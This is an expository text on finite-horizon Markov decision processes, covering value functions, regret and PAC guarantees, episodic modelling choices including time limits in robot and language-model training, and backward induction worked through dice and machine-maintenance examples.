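# Finite-horizon Markov decision processes and the guarantees they give for learned policies

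## The finite-horizon model and its value functions

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent (a person, a controller, a computer program) observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The state then changes at random, with odds that depend on the action. In the finite-horizon version, each episode ends after a fixed number of these steps, and a new one begins. Planners have used such models for stock control and the replacement of worn equipment. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves through experience, also uses them, but its agent does not know the odds in advance.

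A dice game has all the parts of a finite-horizon Markov decision process. The player rolls a die up to three times, can stop after any roll, and scores the last face shown. Formally, the game is a tuple of six parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, H, P, r, \rho)$.

| Part | Symbol | In the dice game |
|---|---|---|
| States | $\mathcal{S}$, with $S$ members | The six faces, and a seventh state, "stopped" |
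| Actions | $\mathcal{A}$, with $A$ members | Keep, or roll again |
| Horizon | $H$ | 3 steps |
| Transition probabilities | $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ | After "roll", each face has probability 1/6; after "keep", the game moves to "stopped" |
| Rewards | $r_h(s,a)$ | At steps 1 and 2, "keep" pays the face and "roll" pays nothing; at step 3 either action pays the face; "stopped" always pays nothing |
| Starting distribution | $\rho$ | The first roll: each face has probability 1/6 |

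The scores run from 1 to 6 for ease of reading. Dividing them by six gives per-step rewards between 0 and 1, as most theorems assume. The subscript $h$ on $P$ and $r$ allows the transition probabilities and rewards to differ from step to step, which makes the process time-inhomogeneous. The dice game is only mildly so, since the one difference is that choosing to roll earns a reward at the last step and not before.

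"Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history does not change the odds of the next state or the reward. Krishnamurthy (2022), in the course notes *Lecture 5*, writes that the current state summarizes the entire past. Rolls of a die satisfy this condition automatically, since two low rolls do not make a six any more likely. When cards are dealt from a pack, a state consisting only of the card on the table breaks the condition, because the odds of the next card depend on which cards are left. The modeller has to add the list of cards already dealt. The next section discusses how the modeller decides what to include in the state.

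### Policies, returns and values

A policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_H)$ assigns probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state at each step. This definition excludes policies that depend on the whole history, but Krishnamurthy proves that none of them can do better than the best policy that depends only on the state and the step.

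The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, $r_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r_H(s_H,a_H)$. It varies with luck, so the theory works with its expectation. The value function gives the expected reward still to come, from step $h$ onward, for an agent that is in state $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big].$$

The action-value function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation, except that the agent takes action $a$ at step $h$ regardless of $\pi$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Some authors, including Krishnamurthy, number the steps from 0 to $H-1$, which only shifts every index by one.

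Computing these functions from the definition would mean averaging over every possible course of an episode. The Bellman equation avoids that. It begins from the terminal condition $V_{H+1}^{\pi}(s) = 0$, since no reward follows the last step, and works back through $h = H, \dots, 1$:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V_h^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, Q_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

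An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. A state's value is the average of its actions' values, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each one.

Suppose the player keeps any 4, 5 or 6 and rolls again on anything lower. At step 3 the score is the face rolled. At step 2 a low face leads to one more roll, which averages 3.5. At step 1 a low face leads to step 2, where three of the faces are worth 3.5 each and the others are worth 4, 5 and 6, for an average of 4.25.

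| Face showing | $V_1^{\pi}$ | $V_2^{\pi}$ | $V_3^{\pi}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging the first column over the opening roll gives 4.625, the value of the whole policy, which the literature writes as $V_1^{\pi}(\rho)$.

The table also shows why the value needs a step index. A 2 is worth 4.25 points at the first step, 3.5 at the second and only 2 at the third, because there are fewer chances left to improve on it. Similarly, whenever rewards are never negative and the rules stay the same throughout, the best value obtainable from a state cannot rise as the steps run out. An agent with four steps left can do anything it could do with three, and then collect whatever reward the fourth brings. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state at step $h$ can be worth more than $H-h+1$.

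The right action can change along with the value. A player who sees a 4 at step 2 should keep it, since the one remaining roll averages 3.5. At step 1 the same player should roll, since two remaining rolls average 4.25 with optimal play. The best policy is worth 4.67 points, while a stationary policy, which chooses actions from the state alone, is worth at most 4.625. The loss is small here, but it is why Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls dependence on the step necessary for optimal behaviour over a finite horizon.

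### Occupancy: the same value, counted forwards

The Bellman equation runs from the end of the episode to the beginning. There is a second way to reach the same number, and it runs in the other direction. The occupancy measure

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\; a_h = a \mid \pi,\; s_1 \sim \rho)$$

is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. At the first step it is just the starting distribution multiplied by the policy's own probabilities. For later steps, one carries the probabilities forward through $P_h$.

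The expected reward at step $h$ is the reward of each state and action, weighted by the probability of being there and taking it. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, adding up the steps gives the expected return:

$$V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

In the dice game, the player who keeps a 4 or better stops at step 1 on each of the faces 4, 5 and 6 with probability 1/6, which contributes 15/6 = 2.5 points. Half of all games reach step 2, where each face has probability 1/12 and the faces 4, 5 and 6 contribute 15/12 = 1.25. A quarter reach step 3, where each face has probability 1/24 and the player keeps any roll, which contributes 21/24 = 0.875. The total is 4.625, as before.

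This form separates the occupancies, which depend on the policy and the model's probabilities, from the rewards, which the designer chooses. If the designer changes the rewards but not the policy, the occupancies stay the same and only the weights in the sum change. A second set of weights can measure a harm, such as wear or injury, and the same occupancies then give its expected total. The occupancies also show which states and actions a policy relies on, and so which ones a data set must contain to evaluate the policy from records.

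### Regret and the PAC guarantee

Both standard measures of learning compare a policy with the best one. $V_h^{*}(s)$ denotes the highest value that any policy can reach from state $s$ at step $h$. A single deterministic policy attains this value at every state and step (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The section on backward induction explains how to find that policy.

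Regret is the total shortfall in value over $K$ episodes of learning, where $\pi^k$ is the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ is the state in which that episode starts:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V_1^{*}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k) \Big).$$

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") is a promise that, after a stated number of episodes $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the learner outputs a policy $\hat\pi$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$:

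$$\Pr\Big( V_1^{*}(\rho) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \le \varepsilon \Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A player who follows the rule of keeping any 4 or better loses a quarter of a point in value whenever the first roll is a 4, and nothing otherwise. The average loss is 1/24 of a point per game, or about 10 points of regret over 240 games. The formula compares expected scores, so a player on a winning streak still accumulates regret. A learning program that settled on this rule would satisfy a PAC guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ points but not one with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

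Regret adds up the losses from every poor episode during learning, while the PAC criterion measures only the quality of the final policy. Steier considers regret appropriate where occasional mistakes are tolerable and argues for the fixed-confidence guarantee where they are not, citing clinical trials as one example.

### Origins

Reasoning backwards from the last decision predates the finite-horizon model. In 1875 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley published a lottery puzzle that Ferguson (1989) reprints in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*. A player draws a ticket, may draw again from those that remain, up to $k$ times in all, and receives the value of the last ticket drawn. Cayley solved it by what is now called backward induction. With four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, his solution gives expected winnings of 2.50 pounds for a player allowed one draw, 3.17 for two, 3.54 for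 three and 4 for four. The puzzle resembles the dice game, but drawn tickets are not replaced, so the state must include which tickets have been drawn. Ferguson distinguishes it from the better-known secretary problem, in which the payoff depends only on how the chosen candidate ranks among the others.

The general theory came from operations research in the 1950s, mainly from the American mathematician Richard Bellman. The classical approach was to list every feasible sequence of decisions and compare the results. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) observed that this becomes unmanageable with even a moderate number of stages and virtually impossible when outcomes are random. He argued that a rule giving the decision for the current state is enough. He wrote the best expected return as a function of the state and the number of stages, and he called the process with unlimited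 stages "fictitious", though useful for mathematical purposes.

Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, applied the idea to a factory machine that may produce defective items or break down. At each stage the choice is to carry on, inspect or replace parts. His function $f_N$ is the expected cost of producing $N$ more items under the best policy. It is a value function indexed by the number of stages remaining, $N = H-h+1$, where $h$ counts stages from the start. Most of the paper studies $f_N$ as $N$ grows without limit, and so treats the long-run problem as an extension of the finite one.

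Learning theorists adopted the finite-horizon model partly because a sum of $H$ bounded rewards is always finite. An endless process needs something else to keep the total finite, usually a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards more. Discounted results can be compared with finite-horizon ones by treating $1/(1-\gamma)$ as an effective horizon, so that $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

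The finite-horizon model also simplifies the statistics. Every episode starts with an independent draw from $\rho$, so running one fixed policy for $K$ episodes yields $K$ independent returns, and ordinary sampling theory applies to their average as an estimate of the policy's value. The analysis is harder when a learner revises its policy between episodes, because its later data depend on its earlier actions. Chen and colleagues count this dependence among the main difficulties of the subject. Restarting still helps, since a mistake can affect the course of an episode for at most $H$ steps. For learning by trial and error, they work mainly in the episodic setting, where the statistical limits are known even when data are very scarce. They write that the discounted counterpart is not yet fully solved.

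### What "guarantee" means

A guarantee in this literature is a theorem stating that an inequality about value, like the two above, holds under certain assumptions. These typically include that the state is Markov, that rewards lie in a known range and that every episode starts from the same distribution. The inequality concerns an average over episodes, so a policy that satisfies it can still have bad episodes. The rule of keeping a 4 or better has an average score within 1/24 of a point of the best possible, but one game in 24 still ends on a 1. The parameter $\delta$ is the probability that unlucky data lead the learner to a policy outside the $\varepsilon$ margin, not the probability that a good policy has a bad episode. Steier advises practitioners to verify the assumptions before they apply any such result. His example is a family of bounds that require rewards and transitions to be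 linear in known features. Someone who applies them to features from an arbitrary deep network may get a precise number with no grounds for trusting it.

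## Stating a real problem as an episodic process

The theory applies to a real task only after someone has defined the task in terms of states, actions, rewards and a horizon. For example, the designer of a robot that carries medicines between hospital wards has to decide what counts as the state, when a run ends, how much weight to give later rewards, and whether one run affects the next. If the designer chooses poorly, the robot may learn the wrong values, or the guarantee the designer hoped to use may not apply.

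### What goes into the state

For the robot, a state that satisfies the Markov condition includes its position, the parcels on board and the battery charge. If the designer leaves out the charge, a robot outside ward 3 with a full battery looks the same to the learner as one about to stall there. Researchers call this state aliasing. The learner gives both situations a single value, between their true values, and chooses actions the same way in both.

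That single value also changes during training, because the robot's policy affects how often it arrives with a low charge. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the missing variable is the time left. The starting state appears to end the episode with probability $1/T$ when the agent stands still for all $T$ steps, but never when the agent always moves away.

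Adding a charge variable with ten levels multiplies the number of states $S$ by ten, and many sample-size bounds grow in proportion to $S$. A practical way to test whether the state lacks something relevant is to compare recorded transitions that have the same state and action. If the step before helps predict what came next, something relevant is missing.

When no sensor can supply the missing variable, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on a hidden state. Designers often give the agent its last few observations or a neural network with memory. Pardo and colleagues expect such methods to help only partly when the missing variable is time, and recommend giving the agent the time left.

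### Fixed and random length

Authors use "episodic" in two senses. Much of learning theory applies it to episodes of fixed length $H$. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024) use it only for tasks, such as blackjack and chess, that end when they reach a terminal state, after a number of steps that can be random. The robot's task has random length if a run ends with the last delivery, and fixed length if the robot works for exactly 200 steps.

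Adding the step number to the state turns the fixed-length case into the other. Let each new state be a pair $(s,h)$, and define

$$\tilde P\big((s',h+1) \mid (s,h),a\big) = P_h(s' \mid s,a) \ \text{ for } h<H, \qquad \tilde P\big(\text{end} \mid (s,H),a\big) = 1,$$

with rewards $\tilde r((s,h),a) = r_h(s,a)$. The new process follows one set of rules throughout and stops on reaching "end". A stationary policy on the pairs is a step-dependent policy on the original states, and it collects the same rewards. The price is $SH$ states in place of $S$.

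The reverse conversion works only if every run must finish within some known number of steps. The designer can then pad short runs with a state that gives no reward, like "stopped" in the dice game. Otherwise any choice of $H$ cuts some runs short. Suppose each step ends the run with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does, and gives a reward of at most 1. About 0.5% of runs last more than 50 steps, and those runs continue for 10 more steps on average, so a model with $H = 50$ understates the value by at most about 0.05.

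No such bound exists if the robot can stop in a corridor and never finish, so Chen, Ross and Youssef assume that every policy reaches the end with probability 1. They also point out that a regret bound converts into a PAC guarantee when the horizon is fixed, but not when the episode length is random. Anyone applying a theorem about "episodic" processes therefore needs to check which kind it covers.

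### Real endings and time limits

Training runs usually stop after a set number of steps, even when the task does not. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library, separates two reasons for stopping. Termination means the run has reached a state that ends it, such as the robot having a flat battery or having fallen down the stairs. In truncation, the experimenter stops the run at a time limit, though the robot could have carried on.

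Many learning methods move the value of a state towards a target made of the latest reward and the current estimate for the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \hat V(s').$$

Bootstrapping means using an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen. No rewards follow a true ending, so the target there is $r$ alone. A common error is to use $r$ alone after a time limit too, which sets the value of a healthy state to zero.

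A task with one state shows the size of the error. Each step gives a reward of 1, the task never ends, and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the true value is 100. The experimenter stops each run after 200 steps, and the program records the stop as a termination. One update in 200 then omits the discounted value of the next state, so the estimate settles where $V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{199}{200} V$, or about 67. Bootstrapping from the last state of every run restores the value of 100.

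If the deadline is part of the task, the value of anything after it is correctly set to zero, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the agent loses nothing when the car would crash just past the line. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

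Pardo and colleagues tested both treatments in 2017, when common software did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of stop. In a small grid world, the reward was 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching another. Each move subtracted 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. A standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. A learner given the remaining time as input stayed put when both goals were too far away. A learner that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the goal with the larger reward, which is optimal if the task has no deadline.

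They then trained simulated robots with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a neural-network policy directly. Across 19 control tasks with ten random seeds each, supplying the remaining time as an input significantly improved performance and stability. The advantage was clearest without discounting, where the standard version often failed badly. On a one-legged hopping robot, the time-aware policy learned to dive forward just before the deadline to gain distance. A policy trained with bootstrapping at the cut-off learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200.

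The paper also explains why programs that ignored the issue had often worked. The time limit may be so long that runs rarely reach it, or an observation such as distance travelled can indicate how much time has passed. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later confirmed that bootstrapping helps, particularly on two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often.

Current software such as Gymnasium returns separate flags for termination and truncation. In the sample code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an empty battery sets the termination flag and the step limit sets the truncation flag. A learner can still bootstrap from the wrong observation if the program restarts the environment automatically, because the next observation then belongs to a new episode. The library *Jaxnasium* (2026) prevents this by storing the last observation of the old episode separately.

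### Discounting as a random stop

A fixed horizon suits a task with a deadline or a natural cycle. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) suggests a horizon of one day for the output of a power plant. If a robot's task has no natural end, the designer can instead weight the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$. The expected total is then the same as if the rewards were unweighted and the task ended after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

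To prove it, let $r_t$ be the reward that the process would pay at step $t$ if it never stopped. After every step a biased coin, independent of the states and actions, stops the run with probability $1-\gamma$. Let $N$ be the number of steps before the stop. The run reaches step $t$ only if it survives $t-1$ tosses, so $\Pr(N \ge t) = \gamma^{t-1}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \Pr(N \ge t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

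The first equality holds because the coin is independent of the rewards and because bounded rewards let us swap the sum and the expectation. Setting every reward to 1 gives the average length of a run, $\mathbb{E}[N] = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the effective horizon.

The equality holds only for averages. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every step gives a reward of 1, the discounted return is exactly 100 in every run, while the undiscounted total up to a random stop has a standard deviation of about 99.5. A limit on the chance of a bad episode under one reading therefore need not hold under the other.

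An effective horizon of 100 is also different from $H = 100$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the steps after the hundredth still hold 37% of the total weight, and a designer who wants to cut off no more than 1% of it needs 459 steps. The coin flips are independent, so the expected number of remaining steps is the same however long the run has lasted, and a stationary policy can be optimal if the rules do not change. With a fixed $H$, the number of remaining steps falls with every step, as in the dice game.

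### Separate or pooled steps

A time-homogeneous model has one probability distribution over next states for each state and action, or $SA$ in all. A time-inhomogeneous model has one for each state, action and step, or $SAH$. With 500 states, 4 actions and 200 steps, the learner must estimate 400,000 distributions instead of 2,000. This has the same effect as adding the step number to the state, which multiplies the number of states by $H$.

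Assuming that the transition probabilities differ between steps is safer if corridors fill up at visiting hours. But if the probabilities are constant, the learner wastes data, because it doesn't use observations from step 10 to estimate the probabilities at step 11. A compromise is to add a variable for morning, afternoon or night, which multiplies the number of states by 3 instead of 200. To check the choice, the designer can estimate the probabilities from early steps and test them on late ones, where clearly worse predictions would mean that the steps can't be pooled.

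Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* that pooling applies to the model but not to the optimal values, which still depend on the step.

### The scale of the rewards

Some theorems assume a reward of at most 1 per step, so that a return can reach $H$, while others assume a total reward of at most 1 per episode. A margin of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is far stricter under the first convention than under the second, so every bound that contains $H$ depends on which convention is used. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) reports results under the two conventions in separate tables.

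For step-dependent models with rewards up to 1 per step, Steier gives the number of episodes needed as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to constants and logarithms. Dividing every reward by $H$ brings the return down to at most 1. A loss of $\varepsilon$ becomes a loss of $\eta = \varepsilon/H$, and the requirement becomes

$$\frac{SAH^3}{(H\eta)^2} = \frac{SAH}{\eta^2}.$$

Zhou and colleagues study time-homogeneous processes whose total reward is at most 1, and the leading term of their bound is $SA/\eta^2$. Two of the three powers of $H$ therefore come from the unit of reward, and the third comes from treating the steps separately. In a 200-step task, confusing the units of reward changes the estimated number of episodes by a factor of $200^2 = 40{,}000$.

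Removing $H$ is less useful in practice than it looks, because the bound has a second term, $S^8A^3/\eta$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this term dominates for ten states and two actions unless $\eta$ is below one in 40 million. An older bound that Zhou and colleagues list keeps a factor of $\log H$, but its second term, $S^2A\log H/\eta$, is smaller than its first once $\eta$ is below 0.1. The older bound therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for a task of this size.

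A limit on the total also allows "spiky" rewards, where the agent receives the entire reward in a single step. This suits tasks in which the agent is scored only once, at the end.

### The reset assumption

Osband and Van Roy illustrate why resets matter with an example they call "heaven and hell". The agent's first action sends it permanently to either a state with reward 1 per step or a state with reward 0, and the agent does not know which action leads where. Without resets, every algorithm has expected regret of at least about $T/2$ over $T$ steps. If the process resets every $H$ steps, the agent learns which action is better in the first episode, and its total expected regret is about $H/2$, however many episodes follow.

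Theorems that do not assume resets need another assumption, typically that some policy can lead from any state to any other, which rules out irreparable damage. The reset assumption allows such damage but limits its effects to one episode. If a hospital robot breaks a lift, however, the lift is still broken when the next morning's run starts, so regret computed from the model leaves out most of the loss.

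Designers can test whether the episodic assumption holds by checking whether the starting states drift over time or differ after different policies. If they do, any effect that carries over between episodes belongs in the state, and the episode should be long enough to include its consequences, for example a week instead of a day.

### Text generation by a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a user asks an assistant built on such a model to book the cheapest train to Lyon. The assistant writes a search request in its first turn. It reads the results and writes a booking request in its second, then reads the confirmation and replies to the user in its third. If each turn is limited to 100 tokens, the conversation can be treated as a process of up to 300 steps, one per token, or of three steps, one per turn.

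| | Tokens as steps | Turns as steps |
|---|---|---|
| State | All the text so far, including the unfinished response | All the text up to the latest message or tool result |
| Action | The next token | A whole response |
| Transition | Add the token; if it closes a turn, add the tool's result or the user's next message as well | Add the response, then the tool's result or the user's next message |
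| Reward | Usually nothing until the last token, then a score for the booking | A score after the last turn, or one after each turn |
| $H$ | 300, the limit on tokens | 3, the limit on turns |

With one question and one answer, the only randomness in the token version is in the choice of tokens, since the next state is the old text plus the new token. The turn version has a single step, and *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. Once tools or users reply, the next state is uncertain in both versions.

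When each token is a step, the steps don't follow the structure of the conversation. Most transitions add one token, but a few add a whole page of search results. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this mixture makes values harder to estimate. They compared PPO using tokens as steps with PPO using turns as steps on a simulated web shop and a box-pushing puzzle, and turns worked better. Since the underlying algorithm was the same, the result supports their choice of step, though only for two tasks and models of at most seven billion parameters. *Stratagem* (2026) gives another reason to use turns, which is that a single reward at the end gives little information about which of several thousand tokens earned it.

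Treating each turn as one step hides what happens inside a response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 100 tokens is one of $10^{500}$ possible actions. The turn version shortens the horizon $H$ only by increasing the number of actions $A$, and the number of possible conversations stays the same. In either version, a bound proportional to $SA$ is useless without further assumptions about how situations resemble one another. The turn version also cannot express a limit on what the assistant may write halfway through a response, because it has no state at that point. Training code can combine the two versions. For example, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns each turn's reward to the token that ends the turn.

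Both versions treat the text as the state, although the text describes only part of the world. The number of seats left on the train affects the outcome whether or not it appears in the search results. Some systems also shorten or rewrite earlier turns, which *Agent-R1* (2025) explicitly allows. If the shortened text omits the travel date, it no longer satisfies the Markov condition. The reset can fail too, because clearing the conversation does not cancel a booked ticket. During training, the designer has to restore the booking system as well as the text.

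Time limits cause the same difficulty for language models as for robots. A response terminates when the model produces an end marker, and is truncated when it reaches the maximum length. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first the limit cut off around 40% of the answers, and these scored zero even if they would have been correct. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, reports that penalising such answers can significantly disrupt training. One remedy it proposes is to leave them out of the update. Many systems cannot bootstrap because they do not estimate the value of an unfinished answer.

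Whether leaving out unfinished answers helps depends on the token limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it helped at 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did worse than a penalty at 32,000. This is plausibly because a short limit interrupts sound work, while an answer still unfinished after 32,000 tokens has often gone wrong. The benefit at 8,000 is disputed, as the paper notes that Skywork's experiments did not show it.

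If users will face the same limit, the cut-off is a real ending and zero is the right score. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) uses this rule to teach the model brevity, marking every answer longer than 8,192 tokens as wrong. The method made reasoning more efficient on average, but the limit was more of a problem for harder questions. More than 75% of the answers to questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded it, compared with 15% on an easier set.

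## Computing the best policy by backward induction

Once the designer has fixed the states, actions, rewards and horizon, and knows the transition probabilities, finding the best policy takes only arithmetic. Backward induction works back from the last step, as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy does, but at each step it uses the largest action value instead of the average.

It starts from $V_{H+1}^{*}(s) = 0$ for every state and computes, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$,

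$$Q_h^{*}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^{*}(s'), \qquad V_h^{*}(s) = \max_a Q_h^{*}(s,a).$$

Together, these lines form the Bellman optimality equation. The algorithm also records an action $\pi_h^{*}(s)$ that attains the maximum. If several actions tie, it can record any of them.

Backward induction is based on Bellman's "principle of optimality". Shimkin (2011), in the lecture notes *Dynamic Programming*, states that the remainder of an optimal policy is optimal for the remaining steps, starting from any state that the policy reaches with positive probability. The principle is limited to these states because a policy can choose poor actions in states it never reaches and still be optimal. Backward induction finds the best action in those states too, which helps if the real system enters one of them.

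### Proof that no policy does better

The proof has to cover policies that randomise or depend on the whole history. Let $U_h(s)$ be the number that the recursion produces, which we have not yet shown to be the highest attainable value. Let $\eta$ be any history up to step $h$ that ends in state $s$, and let $W_h(\eta)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onward, given $\eta$, under an arbitrary policy $\pi$. We claim that $W_h(\eta) \le U_h(s)$, with equality if the agent follows $\pi^{*}$ from step $h$ on.

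At step $H+1$ both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds at step $h+1$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_h(\eta) &= \sum_a \pi(a \mid \eta)\Big[r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{h+1}(\eta,a,s')\Big] \\
&\le \sum_a \pi(a \mid \eta)\Big[r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{h+1}(s')\Big] \\
&\le \max_a \Big[r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{h+1}(s')\Big] = U_h(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

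The first inequality follows from the claim at step $h+1$, and the second holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Under $\pi^{*}$ both become equalities, so the claim holds at step $h$ and, by induction, at every step. Therefore $U_h = V_h^{*}$.

The best policy $\pi^{*}$ is deterministic and depends only on the state and the step, so neither memory nor randomness can improve on it. It is also best from every starting state, whatever $\rho$ is. The first line of the proof uses the Markov condition by assuming that the probabilities depend on $s$ and $a$ but not on the rest of $\eta$. If the designer has left the battery charge out of the robot's state, the proof fails at that line. Zhang (2025), in *MDP Basics and Planning*, gives a similar induction but compares $\pi^{*}$ only with policies that depend on just the state and the step.

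### The machine example

A factory has a machine for five steps. At each step, if the machine works, the operator can run it or spare it. Running it earns 1 and then breaks it with probability 0.2. Sparing it earns 0.6 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

At step 5, running is worth 1 and sparing is worth 0.6, so the operator runs. At step 4, running is worth $1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$ and sparing is worth $0.6 + 1 = 1.6$. The table gives the same calculation for the earlier steps, back to the first. Its last column, computed forwards from the first step, gives the probability that the machine still works at the start of each step.

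| Step | Value of running | Value of sparing | $V_h^{*}$(working) | Best action | Probability of still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | Run | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Run | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.4 | 2.44 | Run | 1 |
| 2 | 2.952 | 3.04 | 3.04 | Spare | 1 |
| 1 | 3.432 | 3.64 | 3.64 | Spare | 1 |

The best policy spares the machine twice and then runs it three times, for an expected return of 3.64.

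### More risk as the end nears

Running the machine instead of sparing it earns 0.4 more immediately but, with probability 0.2, loses everything the machine would have earned later. The operator should therefore run it exactly when $0.2\,V_{h+1}^{*} < 0.4$, or $V_{h+1}^{*} < 2$. The expected later earnings are 2.44 after step 2 and 1.8 after step 3, so the operator should spare the machine at step 2 and run it at step 3. The best action changes because fewer steps remain in which to earn, even though the machine and the probability of breaking it are the same at both steps.

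The optimal policy breaks the machine in $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$ of episodes. In 12.8% of episodes, the machine breaks on the last run, and the model assigns no loss to the break because the next episode begins with a working machine. The hopping robot that learned to dive just before its deadline exploited the same feature of a finite horizon.

Lengthening the episode does not remove this behaviour. With 200 steps, the best policy spares the machine for the first 197 steps and runs it for the last three, so it still breaks the machine in 48.8% of episodes. It earns 120.64, while a policy that always spares the machine earns 120 and never breaks it. The riskier policy is optimal because reward is the only objective, even though it earns only about half a percent more.

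If a working machine has value after the episode, the designer can represent that value with a terminal reward, which replaces the zero at $V_{H+1}^{*}$. In this example, any terminal reward above 2 for a working machine makes sparing optimal at every step.

A stationary policy cannot switch actions near the end of the episode. Always running earns $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 = 3.36$ and breaks the machine in 67.2% of episodes. Always sparing earns 3. Choosing between the two actions at random, with the same probabilities at every step, does no better than always running. In the five-step problem, the best stationary policy therefore has an expected return 0.28 lower than the optimal policy, and it also breaks the machine more often.

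### What the computation costs

For each state and step, the algorithm evaluates $A$ actions, and each evaluation sums over up to $S$ next states. The total is therefore of order $HS^2A$ arithmetic operations, a bound that appears as a theorem in lecture notes from Georgia Tech. For a hospital robot with 500 states, 4 actions and 200 steps, this is 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. If each action can lead to only a few states, the sums are shorter and the algorithm needs fewer operations. Comparing all deterministic policies for the same robot would mean evaluating $A^{HS} = 4^{100{,}000}$ of them.

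The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, but a learner can estimate them from data and run the algorithm as though the estimates were exact. Chen and colleagues call this the model-based approach. A later section shows how much worse the policy gets when the estimated breakage rate is wrong.

Backward induction takes time proportional to $H$, but complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input. A horizon of one million takes only 20 digits in binary, and each further digit doubles the number of steps. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is P-complete when $H$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. For a horizon written in binary, the known upper and lower bounds on the problem's complexity remained far apart. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*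 (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this version is EXPTIME-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Even deciding whether a given action is a best first action is EXPTIME-complete.

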